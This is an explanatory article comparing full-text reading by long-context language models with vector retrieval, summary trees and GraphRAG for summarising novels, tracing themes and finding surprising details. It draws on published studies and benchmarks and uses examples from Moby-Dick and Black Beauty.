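# Long-context models and retrieval for summarising books, finding themes and surfacing surprising findings

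## Questions about a whole text, and the two ways to answer them

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions about a text they are given, such as a contract, a folder of interview transcripts or a novel. There are two main ways to do this when the text is as long as a book. The model can process the whole text and then answer, or a search program can pick out a few passages and pass only those to the model. Which works better depends a lot on the question.

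Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* is roughly 210,000 words long, but one line is enough to answer where the harpooner Queequeg was born. His birthplace, the island of Rokovoko, is given at the start of chapter 12. The question of how the novel's view of loyalty changes depends on scenes throughout the book. Early on, loyalty is the friendship that Ishmael, the narrator, forms with Queequeg at an inn. In chapter 36, it is an oath that Captain Ahab draws from his crew to hunt one white whale to the death. Much later, the first mate, Starbuck, stands with a loaded musket outside the cabin where Ahab sleeps, fearing that the captain will get them all killed, and puts the gun back in its rack. No sentence in the book states what these scenes add up to, so an answer has to compare them, in order, along with many others.

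The question about Queequeg is a *local question* because its answer lies in one or a few passages. The question about loyalty is a *whole-document question* because its answer depends on large parts of the text or all of it. Many papers call this a "global question". Microsoft's *BenchmarkQED*, a set of tools for testing question-answering systems, divides questions about 1,397 health news articles in the same way. One local question asks why junior doctors in South Korea were on strike in February 2024. A global one asks what the main public health challenges are across all the articles and what people are doing about them.

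Microsoft treats the two types of question as ends of a spectrum, and many questions about novels fall in between. One example is how many other ships Ahab's ship, the *Pequod*, meets in *Moby-Dick*. There are nine, and each meeting is easy to find, but a search that misses one gets the count wrong. The type of some questions depends on the answer. A single passage can show that someone aboard urges Ahab to turn back, but showing that no one ever does would require checking the entire book.

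### Tokens, windows and chunks

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which average about three quarters of an English word, so *Moby-Dick* is about 280,000 tokens long. The *context window* is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once, and it has to fit the text, the question and the answer. Anthropic, which makes Claude, counts a model's output towards the window, including the reasoning it writes before it replies. A *long-context model* has a window that can hold a whole book, in practice from about 128,000 tokens to several million. *Full-text reading* means putting the entire text into the window and asking the question in one pass.

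Retrieval starts by splitting the book into *chunks*, usually of a few hundred tokens. For each chunk, software computes an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning, so that similar passages get similar lists. It does the same for the question. *Vector retrieval* then picks the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's and gives only those to the model. This is the simplest form of *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. In *agentic retrieval*, the model runs several searches in turn, choosing each one based on what it has found so far. Searches are usually measured by their *recall*, the share of the necessary passages that they find. A system that found six of the nine ships would have a recall of two thirds.

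Whichever way the text arrives, the model also has its *parametric memory*, meaning what it learned in training rather than what it reads in its context window. *Moby-Dick* and a century of criticism are almost certainly in the training data of every large model, so a model can produce a sensible answer about loyalty aboard the *Pequod* without being given the book. That is harmless for a curious reader but ruins a test, because a high score may then measure memory instead of reading. Researchers call this *contamination*, and it is a good reason to test models on novels too recent to be in their training data.

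Answers to questions about a whole text are also hard to grade. A short program can check an answer such as "Rokovoko", but there is no answer key for how a novel treats loyalty, and human readers are slow and expensive. Many researchers therefore use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades or compares the answers of other systems. In the procedure Microsoft describes, the judge receives a question and two competing answers and decides which is better on one named quality. The order of the answers alternates so that neither has an advantage from coming first. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and a system's win rate is its average score over many trials.

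Microsoft's four qualities are comprehensiveness (does the answer cover all relevant aspects?), diversity (does it offer varied perspectives?), empowerment (does it help the reader reach an informed judgment?) and relevance. None of these measures correctness, so a fluent, wide-ranging answer that got the book wrong could win on all four. The tools can score correctness too, but only against a right answer that someone has supplied, and whole-document questions usually don't have one.

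### From five pages to a shelf of novels

Retrieval came first because small context windows left little choice. Steven Johnson helped build NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about one's own documents. In a comment reposted by Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about language models, Johnson recalled that in the summer of 2022 the team could fit about 1,500 words into the window. That is about 2,000 tokens, or five pages, so *Moby-Dick* would have needed 140 such windows.

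With a window that small, a program had to select which text to give the model. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*, describe RAG as an established method for data that exceed the window. The system fetches records that are each relevant to the question and together small enough to fit. The main alternative was *map-reduce summarising*, in which the model summarises or answers from each part of the text separately and then merges the results. This covers the whole text, but it takes one model call for every part, and the model never gets two distant chapters together in their original wording.

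Context windows then grew quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, could take 128,000 tokens. By November 2024, Johnson put NotebookLM's limit at 1.5 million words (about 2 million tokens), or effectively 25 million words with "various other tricks".

Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, which is 400 tokens, or 300 words, a page. At that rate, a 300-page book is about 90,000 words, or 120,000 tokens. A 500,000-word novel, a little shorter than *War and Peace*, is about 670,000 tokens.

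The leading models of late 2026 can hold either. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among current models and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon behind them. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of 1 million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, with a maximum input of 922,000, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same limits for its predecessor. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which is cheaper than Carbon, also takes a million tokens, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (2026). Subquadratic, a specialist company, presents a model with a much larger window of 4 million tokens in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model*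 (2026), though the model takes 45 seconds to begin its answer when that window is full.

| Date | Model or tool | Window (tokens) | English words | 300-page books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | NotebookLM, in development | about 2,000 | 1,500 | five pages |
| Late 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 128,000 | 96,000 | 1 |
| November 2024 | NotebookLM | about 2 million | 1.5 million | 16 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (input only) | 922,000 | 690,000 | 7 |
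| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 million | 750,000 | 8 |
| December 2026 | SubQ Savant | 4 million | 3 million | 33 |

Nearly all of the growth in maximum input length came before 2025. Today's strongest models accept about half as much text as NotebookLM could two years ago. This hardly matters for a single book, because almost any novel fits, but an archive, a long series or a company's files may still be too long.

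A reader may also get a smaller window than the specification sheet lists. Claude Opus 4.8 has a 1-million-token window through Anthropic's developer interface, but 500,000 tokens in the chat application on a paid plan, according to Anthropic's help page. The 500,000-word novel fits only in the larger window.

Price is the other practical limit. According to TrustList, OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, and doubles that rate for the whole request once the input passes 272,000 tokens. Reading a 300-page book costs about a dollar, and the 500,000-word novel costs nearly $11. *Moby-Dick* just exceeds the threshold and costs around $4.50. Ten retrieved chunks of 300 tokens would cost about two cents. If the processed text is stored between questions, it is billed at the cached rate of 40 cents per million tokens. Each further question about the 300-page book then adds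 about five cents for the text, which is much closer to the price of retrieval.

Subquadratic, which sells long-context models, argues for reading the whole text because retrieval and compression may discard information before it is clear whether that information is relevant. Despite the company's commercial interest, the argument is still strong for whole-document questions, since nobody can say in advance which chapters of *Moby-Dick* bear on loyalty. But a context window only limits how much text a model can accept, and a model may accept a million tokens and make poor use of many of them.

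### Themes are a matter for summary, not search

Research on summarising, which long predates these models, distinguishes generic from query-focused summaries. A *generic* summary covers a text without regard to any particular interest. *Surveying the Landscape of Text Summarization with Deep Learning* (2023) describes a *query-focused* summary as one that addresses a specific question or topic and includes information only so far as it bears on that question. *Automatic Text Document Summarization using Semantic-based Analysis* (2018) traces the idea to a 1998 information retrieval paper by Tombros and Sanderson, whose work White, Jose and Ruthven extended to web pages in 2003.

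The early methods closely resembled search. According to the 2023 survey, one of the simplest matched keywords in the query with those in the source text, while others ranked sentences by their relevance to the query. This is a reasonable approach to a request such as "summarise what this report has to say about flooding", because sentences about flooding tend to contain that word or a closely related one.

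RAG fails on the question "What are the main themes?", and Edge and colleagues argue that this is because the question inherently calls for query-focused summarisation rather than retrieval. Search assumes that each passage is relevant or irrelevant on its own. But no passage of a novel resembles the phrase "main themes", and hardly any passage is irrelevant to it. A theme has to recur, so a single passage isn't enough to identify one. Starbuck's scene with the musket could be an isolated moment of suspense, and only its relation to the oath and to the friendship at the inn makes it part of something larger. To choose which passages to fetch, someone would already need to know roughly the themes the search is meant to find.

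The loyalty question is slightly better suited to search because it supplies a word to look for. But a search for that word could miss the musket scene, which is about loyalty whether or not the word occurs in it. Even a list of loyal and disloyal acts would not show how the book's view of them changes.

The two jobs also get mixed up in evaluation. *Query-Focused Event Summarization* (2026) notes that existing studies of query-focused summarising typically assume perfect retrieval, meaning that researchers give the summariser the right documents and grade what it writes. A good score then shows that a model can summarise relevant material that someone else has found. The paper introduces a set of test questions about events and marks which documents are relevant to each one, so that researchers can measure the search separately.

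### Three tasks, and what a good answer to each would be

The most familiar whole-document task is *summarising* the book. Readers' complaints are the best guide to what they want from a summary. *FABLES* (2024), a study in which people who had read the books judged machine-written summaries of them, sorts these complaints into types. Some readers objected to omissions, such as several principal antagonists missing from one summary. Others found events in the wrong order, such as a misplaced marriage proposal. One satisfied reader wrote that things were in sequence and that the summary covered the main points. A good summary therefore makes only claims that the text supports, keeps events in order, and gives things space roughly in proportion to their importance in the book. The last requirement is the hardest to check, because a summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true.

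*Finding themes* is a more abstract task. One reader in *FABLES* complained that the summary left out a pattern rather than a plot event, because it never mentioned the metaphors of water, pools and beaches that recur throughout the novel. A good answer names the pattern, points to the passages where it appears, and describes how it develops from beginning to end. It should also be particular to the book. "Obsession, fate and the power of nature" is true of *Moby-Dick* and many other sea stories, and a model could produce the phrase from parametric memory or from the blurb. A more specific answer would be "Loyalty begins as a bond between equals and ends as obedience to a man whom his own mate believes mad", which a reader could check against the text and dispute.

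*Surprising findings* are contradictions, oddities and other details that do not fit. In chapter 3 of *Moby-Dick*, the narrator picks out a tall sailor named Bulkington and describes him with some care. Chapter 23 is a short, exalted tribute to the same man, and Melville never mentions him in the 112 chapters that follow. A good surprising finding must be true, checkable against specific passages, and contrary to what the rest of the book, or common opinion about it, would lead a reader to expect. Bulkington's disappearance meets all of these conditions, but a system that retrieved only the two passages about him would find just a sailor whom the narrator admires. It can only report his absence reliably if it has covered the later chapters. Made-up answers are also more likely to look good here than in summarising, because a contradiction that a model invents may look more striking than any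 that the author left in.

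## Why vector retrieval misses what runs through a whole book

Vector retrieval gives a language model the few passages of a book that most resemble the question. In a novel, these usually make up less than 1% of the text, and the software scores each passage separately. These two limits cause most of the problems with questions about a whole document.

### From a novel to three chunks

In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a basic version of vector retrieval on 103 full-length novels, the English ones averaging more than 250,000 tokens. They split each novel into chunks of 512 tokens, a little over a page. The software indexed each book once, storing an embedding, also called a *vector*, for every chunk. It then compared each question's vector with every vector in the index and passed the three most similar chunks to a language model, which either answered the question or marked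 it as unanswerable.

The usual measure of similarity, which Fu, Do and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionRetriever*, also use, is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

similarity(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ × ‖c‖)

Here q is the question's vector and c is the chunk's. The top of the fraction multiplies each number in q by the matching number in c and adds up the results. Dividing by the vectors' lengths means that only their directions affect the similarity. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If vectors had only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) would have a similarity of 1 with a chunk at (6, 8) and 0 with a chunk at (4, −3). Real embeddings often have a thousand numbers or more, but the calculation is the same.

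A novel of 250,000 tokens splits into about 488 chunks of 512 tokens. The software passes *k* of these chunks to the model, so with *k* = 3 the model gets 1,536 tokens.

| Chunks passed on (k) | Tokens | Share of a 250,000-token novel |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,536 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 5,120 | 2% |
| 50 | 25,600 | 10% |
| 100 | 51,200 | 20% |

To answer where Queequeg was born, 0.6% of the book is more than enough. Microsoft says vector retrieval works for local questions because the passage with the answer tends to resemble the question, so it is among the nearest vectors. When retrieval misses the right passage, a better language model helps little, and the twelve models that Du and colleagues tested with this method all scored between 43.5% and 52.3%.

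### A theme resembles no passage

*Automated Motif Indexing on the Arabian Nights* (Alyami and Finlayson, 2026) cites the narrative scholar H. Porter Abbott, who distinguishes motifs from themes. A *motif* is a concrete thing, image or phrase that a story repeats, while a *theme* is an abstract idea that motifs help to suggest. In *Wuthering Heights*, windows are a motif that supports the themes of escape, exclusion and imprisonment. A chunk in which someone looks in through a window will probably contain the word "window", but it need not contain "exclusion" or anything close to it.

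Embeddings, which are meant to represent meaning and not just words, seem to bridge that gap less well than their reputation suggests. In *Position*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared leading embedding models with a crude baseline that only registers which tokens occur in a text. The models were far ahead on standard tests, but their lead almost disappeared on seven datasets about implied meaning, such as what a speaker is hinting at or which side a speaker is on. Sun and colleagues blame the training data, which consist largely of pairs such as a search query and a page that answers it, where literal overlap is often enough to make the match. The study did not test novels, but a theme is a kind of implied meaning, and an embedding that misses a hint in one sentence is unlikely to detect a pattern of which that sentence is only a part.

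Embedding models also rank passages by features unrelated to relevance. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* that the models favour short passages, literal matches, repeated names and material near the start of a passage. In a test designed as a worst case, the models had to choose between a passage containing the answer and an artificial one that combined several of these features but lacked the answer. They chose the right passage less than 10% of the time. But literal matches are likely to mislead a search for a theme in the same way. If the theme is loyalty, a minor character's speech about it will outrank the scene with Starbuck and the musket. Surprising findings are even harder to search for, because nobody can describe them in advance and because embedding models favour passages that mention the expected answer, as Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg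 (2026) found in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*.

Starting from a concrete motif makes the search easier, but the motif may appear in more places than retrieval returns. A published index of motifs in the *Arabian Nights* lists 12 pages for the viper and its variants. Alyami and Finlayson searched the text by keyword, checked the results by hand and found at least 175 occurrences. If each is in a separate chunk, the top three chunks would contain less than 2% of them, and the top hundred would contain at most 57%.

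### Crowded lists and stray pronouns

Because the software scores each chunk separately, it can choose three chunks from the same scene. Suppose the question about loyalty in *Moby-Dick* matches the scene in chapter 36 where the crew swears to hunt the whale. The chunks just before and after cover the same scene in much the same words, so they match almost as well. The three chunks can then fill all three places, leaving none for the inn or the musket. This matters little for a local question, which one good chunk can answer.

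Chunks also lose context from the surrounding pages. Fu and colleagues give the example of a document about Chicago that refers to it as "the city". A chunk with that phrase may be the right one, but nothing in it connects it with a question about Chicago. In novels, phrases like "he" and "that night" often depend on earlier paragraphs, sometimes earlier chapters. The horse who narrates Anna Sewell's *Black Beauty* (1877) goes by six names, from Darkie to Old Crony, as he passes between owners. Another horse, Ginger, tells her own life story in the first person, and a chunk from the middle of it gives no sign that "I" now refers to her.

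Longer chunks include more context, but they can make retrieval worse. In *SitEmb-v1.5*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval on the task of finding a scene in a book, varying only the chunk length and keeping the total amount of retrieved text the same. Recall fell steadily as the chunks got longer. A single vector has to represent everything in its chunk, so the more a chunk contains, the less any one detail affects the vector.

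Some chunks matter only because of another chunk. Fu and colleagues give the example of a question about Chicago's population at the time of the Great Fire. A sentence dating the fire to 1871 is needed to pick the right population figure, but its similarity score may be low because it isn't about population.

### The cough in *Black Beauty*

The answer to many questions about a whole document is a relation between passages, so no single passage contains it. *Reading Between the Chapters* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) works through an example from *Black Beauty*: which cough is heard three times, and what does it come to mean?

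In chapter 16 of Sewell's *Black Beauty*, the narrator hears another horse, Ginger, coughing while their stable burns. In chapter 24, Ginger has a short cough after a hard season of hunting. When the two horses meet years later on a London cab stand, in chapter 40, she is worn out and coughs frequently. Smoke would explain the first cough, and hard riding the second. A reader needs all three scenes to see a decline, and Sewell never writes that the cough stands for one.

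Sumit and colleagues were building a retrieval system called LadderRAG, and they asked its first version this question. It fetched six passages from five chapters, but none from Chapters 16, 24 or 40. Two of the passages were about a cab driver, Jerry, and his cough. The system answered that the cough was Jerry's, "heard thrice in Chapter 45", and that it marked his declining health.

The answer names a cough, repeats the number three and offers a meaning, so a reader who had forgotten the book would have little reason to doubt it. But it places all three occurrences in the one chapter that the search found, when they should have been spread over half the novel. The model had six passages and a one-line outline of each chapter, which gave it no good way to rule out coughs elsewhere. The answer could have included that caveat, but it presented the sample as if it were the whole book.

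The same thing can happen with any broad question. A model given three chunks of a novel and asked for the main themes can always name some, because even three pages contain themes. The reader sees a confident list, with no sign that the model didn't see 99% of the book.

### A test made of distant chapters

Sumit and colleagues collected 1,853 questions of this kind into a test called CrossChapterQA. It covers 14 English books published between 1817 and 1912, including *Persuasion*, *Little Women* and several volumes of Sherlock Holmes. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the questions while working through each book chapter by chapter. For each question, it also listed the sections (chapters, in most books) needed to answer it, with evidence from each.

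Automatic checks confirmed that every question needs at least two sections and that these are not next to each other, except in *A Christmas Carol*, which is divided into five long parts. No question may name a chapter, since that would tell a system where to look. Just over half of the questions need three sections, and the first and last are typically half a book apart. Each question belongs to one of eight types, based on how its passages are related.

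| Relation | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring device | 360 | How a black beard keeps returning as a false clue (*The Hound of the Baskervilles*) |
| Setup and payoff | 317 | Which of the worn-out mare's wishes the narrator later shares (*Black Beauty*) |
| Arc | 240 | How the dog's masters range from fair to fatal to ideal (*The Call of the Wild*) |
| Local element, global function | 209 | Why the detective has a green lamp taken off a boat (*The Sign of the Four*) |
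| Document-wide technique | 201 | How keeping and breaking secrets organises the book (*The Railway Children*) |
| Framing symmetry | 187 | How the ending matches the hidden face of the opening (*The Invisible Man*) |
| Multi-hop chain | 170 | How Kala's death leads to Tarzan becoming king (*Tarzan of the Apes*) |
| Ordering rationale | 169 | Why Mrs Smith's revelation comes only after the concert (*Persuasion*) |

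For the answer key, Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.7 Sol each answered every question. GPT-6 Astra graded each pair of answers without being told which model wrote which, and the better answer became the reference, or both did if they tied. The most useful part of the test is probably the list of required sections, because it can be used to measure *location recall*, the share of those sections that appear among the retrieved passages, and so distinguish search failures from reading failures.

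The first LadderRAG went beyond plain vector retrieval. As well as cutting books into passages of about 400 tokens, it wrote summaries of the sections and several overviews of the whole book. A small model sorted questions by how much of the book they seemed to need. For the 55% it labelled local, the system retrieved six passages from a single similarity ranking. It used three summaries and four passages for intermediate questions, and two high-level summaries and no passages for global ones.

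Sumit and colleagues ran 1,119 of the questions through this system. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then flagged 191 answers (17.1%) because their main point contradicted the reference or concerned different events or characters. Location recall averaged 0.34 for the flagged answers and 0.46 for the rest, and for 36% of the flagged answers the system had retrieved none of the sections it needed. Sumit and colleagues attribute most of the failures to retrieval, and in particular to near-identical passages from one chapter crowding out passages from the other end of the link.

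The difference between 0.34 and 0.46 probably understates the problem, because an answer written without retrieving any passages counts as having a recall of zero. The global route never retrieves passages and failed least often, so its zeros pull down the average recall of the answers that passed.

The grading was also lenient, since partial answers and refusals both passed. In 127 cases (11%), the system replied that the passages did not contain the information. If none of these were among the flagged answers, the system failed to answer 28% of the questions properly. The model may also have made up for some of the missing chapters with what it remembered from training, since the books are all classics.

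Failure rates varied with the type of relation. The judge flagged 24% of answers about a small detail with a larger role and 23% of those about a setup and its payoff. These answers depend on two specific scenes and fail if either is missed. The rate was 10–11% for arcs, document-wide techniques and the ordering of chapters. Sumit and colleagues attribute this lower rate to the book-level overviews, which cover these topics. The judge may also have been more lenient here, since a vague answer about narrative technique is hard to contradict.

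### How much one vector can rank

Better embeddings might fix some of these problems. There is a mathematical limit to how good embeddings can get, but it is far off for a single novel.

The limit is easiest to see with vectors of two numbers. Only direction counts, so the chunks and the question are all points on a circle, and the top k chunks are always neighbours along it. Two chunks on opposite sides can never be the top two if other chunks lie between them on both sides, however the question is worded. Longer vectors allow more combinations, but for any fixed length, a large enough collection will contain sets of chunks that no question can retrieve as the top k.

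Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, turned this into a formula. Take n passages, and require that for every possible set of k passages there is some question vector that ranks exactly those k at the top. Require also a gap of at least 2γ between the similarity of the last passage in the set and that of the first one outside it. The length d of the vectors must then satisfy

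d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of size k. The proof is short. Question vectors that return different sets have to be at least 2γ apart, and only so many points with that spacing fit on a sphere in d dimensions.

With γ at 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, each vector needs at least 23 numbers for 1,000 passages and k = 10, and at least 135 for k = 100. The embedding models they tested use between 1,024 and 4,096, well above the formula's minimum for a novel with 488 chunks. The formula does understate how many numbers are needed. When the researchers optimised the vectors directly, without using any text, they needed more than 18 numbers to return every possible pair out of 100 passages, while the formula gives 4. But extrapolating from the same experiment suggests that 1,024 numbers would be enough for every pair among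 4 million passages.

Actual embedding models fall far short of that. Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short descriptions of people and what they like. Each of its 1,000 questions has the form "who likes X?" and exactly two correct answers. The answers come from only 46 of the descriptions, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair of them. A smaller version of the test contains only those 46 descriptions.

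| Method | Recall in the top 100 of 50,000 | Recall in the top 2 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| Gemini Embedding | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Promptriever, the best single-vector model | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, several vectors per passage | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25, a keyword search | 93.6% | 97.8% |

In principle, 12 numbers per vector are enough for the version with 46 descriptions, so vector length can't be what holds these models back. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, where they prove that the length needed by the best possible embeddings grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size. This helps explain how vectors of about a thousand numbers can serve billions of items.

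In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) traced the difficulty to the question's vector. They kept the passages' vectors fixed and, for each question in 20 datasets, searched for the best possible question vector. On nearly every dataset, this vector retrieved at least 95% of the right passages. The vectors that embedding models produced rarely retrieved half, and often retrieved less than a quarter.

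Extra training didn't fix the problem. One of the datasets, BRIGHT, consists of complex questions that often share few words with the passages that help answer them, so it is the closest test here to asking about a theme. After training on some of the questions, a Qwen3 model had a recall of 98% on those and 25% on new ones. So there may well be a query vector that would retrieve the passages about loyalty in *Moby-Dick*, but the model doesn't produce it when given the word "loyalty".

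Giving each passage several vectors, typically one per token, helps a good deal on LIMIT. *UIBK-Embedding* (2026) reports a recall of 91.4% on the small version with such a model. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some sets of questions and passages, single vectors would have to be exponentially large to rank everything correctly, while a moderate number of vectors per passage would be enough. Both results concern finding passages that fit a description, so they don't show whether anyone can describe the passages behind a theme beforehand.

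### Longer lists, second looks, keywords and prefixes

Practitioners have long known that the top three chunks are often not enough, and the simplest remedy is to retrieve more. Wu and colleagues measured how often a standard Qwen3 embedding model found the passage behind a reader's note about the plot, using seven books split into chunks of around 200 tokens. Recall was 44% in the top 10, 53% in the top 20 and 69% in the top 50. Longer lists help, but nearly a third of the passages were still missing from the top 50, and this task is much closer to answering a local question than a thematic one.

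Microsoft went further and raised the limit for vector retrieval from 8,000 tokens of news articles to 120,000, and then to a million, which was most of the collection. Both times, it still scored below LazyGraphRAG, Microsoft's own system, which uses a language model to judge the relevance of chunks. The scores came from an LLM judge, so the result deserves some caution. In any case, retrieving enough chunks to cover most of a book amounts to full-text reading.

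In *reranking*, a stronger model processes the question and the candidate passages together after the first search and puts the candidates in a better order. Gemini 2.5 Pro got all 1,000 LIMIT questions right when Weller and colleagues gave it the questions and all 46 descriptions at once. With a whole novel, though, a reranker normally receives only the candidates from the first search, so it can't recover chapters 16, 24 and 40 if that search missed them.

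Keyword search did better on LIMIT than any embedding model, and it is good at finding names and odd phrases, but it does badly when the query and the text use different words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the things people like with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", the keyword method BM25 lost 89% of its score on the small version, while the embedding model Qwen3 lost 39%. Sumit and colleagues had the same problem with a question about a "blistered heel", because the book describes a blister on the heels. Many systems combine keywords with embeddings so that each can find passages the other misses, but neither is much use for a scene like the one with the musket.

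One way to address the lost context is to have a language model write a sentence or two placing each chunk in the book, then embed this prefix with the chunk. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write such prefixes for one of their books. Across seven existing embedding models, the change in top-10 recall ranged from a loss of about four points to a gain of about three.

Training made far more difference. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 on questions about stories and on 1.6 million notes that readers had attached to passages on a Chinese book site. This raised its recall in the top 10 from 44% to 60% with no added context. A version that also used the surrounding text reached 63%. Apparently, an embedding model benefits more from training on what readers associate with a passage than from information about where the passage comes from.

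The first version of LadderRAG already had keyword search and prefixes when it searched for the cough. Even for the answers that passed, it found fewer than half of the required sections on average. A later version that limited the number of passages from any one chapter found more, but the first version did best on questions it answered from summaries, without retrieving any passages.

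## Retrieval over summaries and graphs

The first version of LadderRAG did best when it answered from summaries. Several other retrieval systems also have a language model read the whole text and write notes on it before anyone asks a question, then search or combine those notes later. A summary of ten chapters may well name a theme that no single passage states. But the model writes its notes without knowing the question, so it may leave out what a reader later asks about.

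### A tree of summaries

*RAPTOR* (Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) cuts a text into chunks of about 100 tokens and computes an embedding for each. A clustering program groups chunks with similar embeddings, wherever in the text they come from, and a language model summarises each group. RAPTOR then repeats these steps on the summaries until there is too little left to group. This produces a tree with the original chunks at the bottom and the broadest summaries at the top. *Moby-Dick* would have about 2,800 chunks at the bottom.

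The program treats the embeddings as a mixture of K bell-shaped clouds of points:

P(x) = π₁ N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(x; μ_K, Σ_K)

Here x is a chunk's embedding, μ and Σ are a cloud's centre and spread, and π is its share of the mixture. A chunk that lies between two clouds can belong to both, so it can contribute to more than one summary. The musket scene in *Moby-Dick* might go into one summary about Starbuck and another about Ahab. But the clusters still depend on embeddings, so the friendship at the inn and the musket scene will appear in the same summary only if their embeddings are similar or a higher level of the tree happens to bring them together.

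Sarthi and colleagues tried two ways of searching the tree. One starts at the top, picks the summaries most similar to the question, then repeats this among the items below them, level by level. The other puts summaries and chunks from all levels into a single list and takes the most similar ones, up to 2,000 tokens (about 20 items). The single list worked better in a test on 20 documents, probably because the mix of overview and detail can vary with the question.

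The tree itself brought only modest gains. With the same embedding and answering models, it raised accuracy from 54.9% to 56.6% on QuALITY, a multiple-choice test on texts of about 5,000 tokens. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, word overlap with the reference answers rose from 29.3% to 30.9%. The paper's headline 20-point improvement on QuALITY comes from comparing RAPTOR using GPT-4 with an older system built on a much weaker model.

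The best evidence that the upper levels help comes from a single story, where accuracy was 57.9% with the original chunks alone and 73.7% with all three levels. Those figures would fit 11 and 14 correct answers out of 19. About 4% of the summaries contained minor fabrications, but Sarthi and colleagues found that these did not spread to higher levels or noticeably affect the answers.

### A graph of who and what

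GraphRAG, which Edge and colleagues developed at Microsoft, groups the contents of a text by which people and things are connected in it. It first cuts the text into chunks. Longer chunks need fewer model calls, but the model misses more of what comes early in them. A language model then lists the important *entities* in each chunk, by default people, places and organisations, and the relationships between them, with a short description of each. It can also list factual claims about the entities. In chapter 36 of *Moby-Dick*, it might list Ahab and the crew as entities and the oath as a relationship between them.

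The software then merges these lists into a graph, where each entity is a node and each relationship is an edge between two nodes. Relationships that the model found more often get more weight. Edge and colleagues merged entities only if their names matched exactly, so the narrator of *Black Beauty* could get a separate node for each of his six names. They say the method generally copes with duplicates because these tend to end up in the same group at the next step.

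That step uses the Leiden algorithm, a standard way to find groups in a network. It divides the graph into *communities* of closely connected nodes, then divides each community again until no further split is possible. At every level, each node belongs to exactly one community.

A language model writes a report on each community, starting with the smallest. If the material for a small community doesn't fit into the context window, the software prioritises the best-connected entities. For a larger community, it replaces detailed descriptions with the reports on the smaller communities inside it. This favours main characters over minor ones. Bulkington, the sailor who disappears from *Moby-Dick*, has few connections and would be among the first to be left out.

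All of this happens before anyone asks a question. To answer one, the software takes all the reports from one level, shuffles them and divides them into batches. The model writes a partial answer from each batch and scores its helpfulness from 0 to 100. The software discards answers that score 0 and adds the rest to a new context window, highest score first, until it is full. The model then writes the final answer from the partial answers in that window. This procedure, called *global search*, is map-reduce summarising with prepared reports in place of the original text.

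GraphRAG also has a *local search*, which starts from the entities most similar to the question and collects their relationships, source passages and reports. According to *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026), local search is the better fit for questions about named entities, and global search returns a nearly empty answer when a document yields fewer than three or four communities. This could be a problem with a short text.

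### Two collections and a control without a graph

Edge and colleagues tested GraphRAG on about 1 million tokens of transcripts from a technology podcast and about 1.7 million tokens of news articles from 2013 to 2023. Building the podcast graph with GPT-4 Turbo took 281 minutes and produced 8,564 nodes and 20,691 edges.

A language model wrote the questions from a short description of each collection. It generated five users, five tasks for each user and five questions for each task, for a total of 125 questions per collection. One question was how the podcast's guests see the effect of privacy laws on technology development.

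The experiment compared six conditions, all with a context window of 8,000 tokens. Four ran GraphRAG at different levels of its hierarchy. The fifth used vector retrieval to fill the window with the most similar chunks. The sixth was a control that used no graph and applied the same map-reduce procedure directly to the source text.

An LLM judge compared the answers in pairs, five times for each question. For comprehensiveness, methods that covered the whole collection had win rates over vector retrieval of 72–83% on the podcasts and 72–80% on the news. For diversity, their win rates were 75–82% on the podcasts and 62–71% on the news. Vector retrieval gave the most direct answers, and the results for empowerment were mixed.

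Edge and colleagues then checked the judge by splitting every answer into separate factual claims and counting them.

| Method | Tokens used per podcast question | Claims per answer, podcasts | Claims per answer, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector retrieval | up to 8,000 | 26.5 | 25.2 |
| Map-reduce over the source text | 1,014,611 | 31.4 | 32.9 |
| GraphRAG, lowest level | 746,100 | 32.3 | 33.1 |
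| GraphRAG, second-lowest level | 565,720 | 32.5 | 31.6 |
| GraphRAG, second-highest level | 225,756 | 32.2 | 32.5 |
| GraphRAG, top level | 26,657 | 32.2 | 34.2 |

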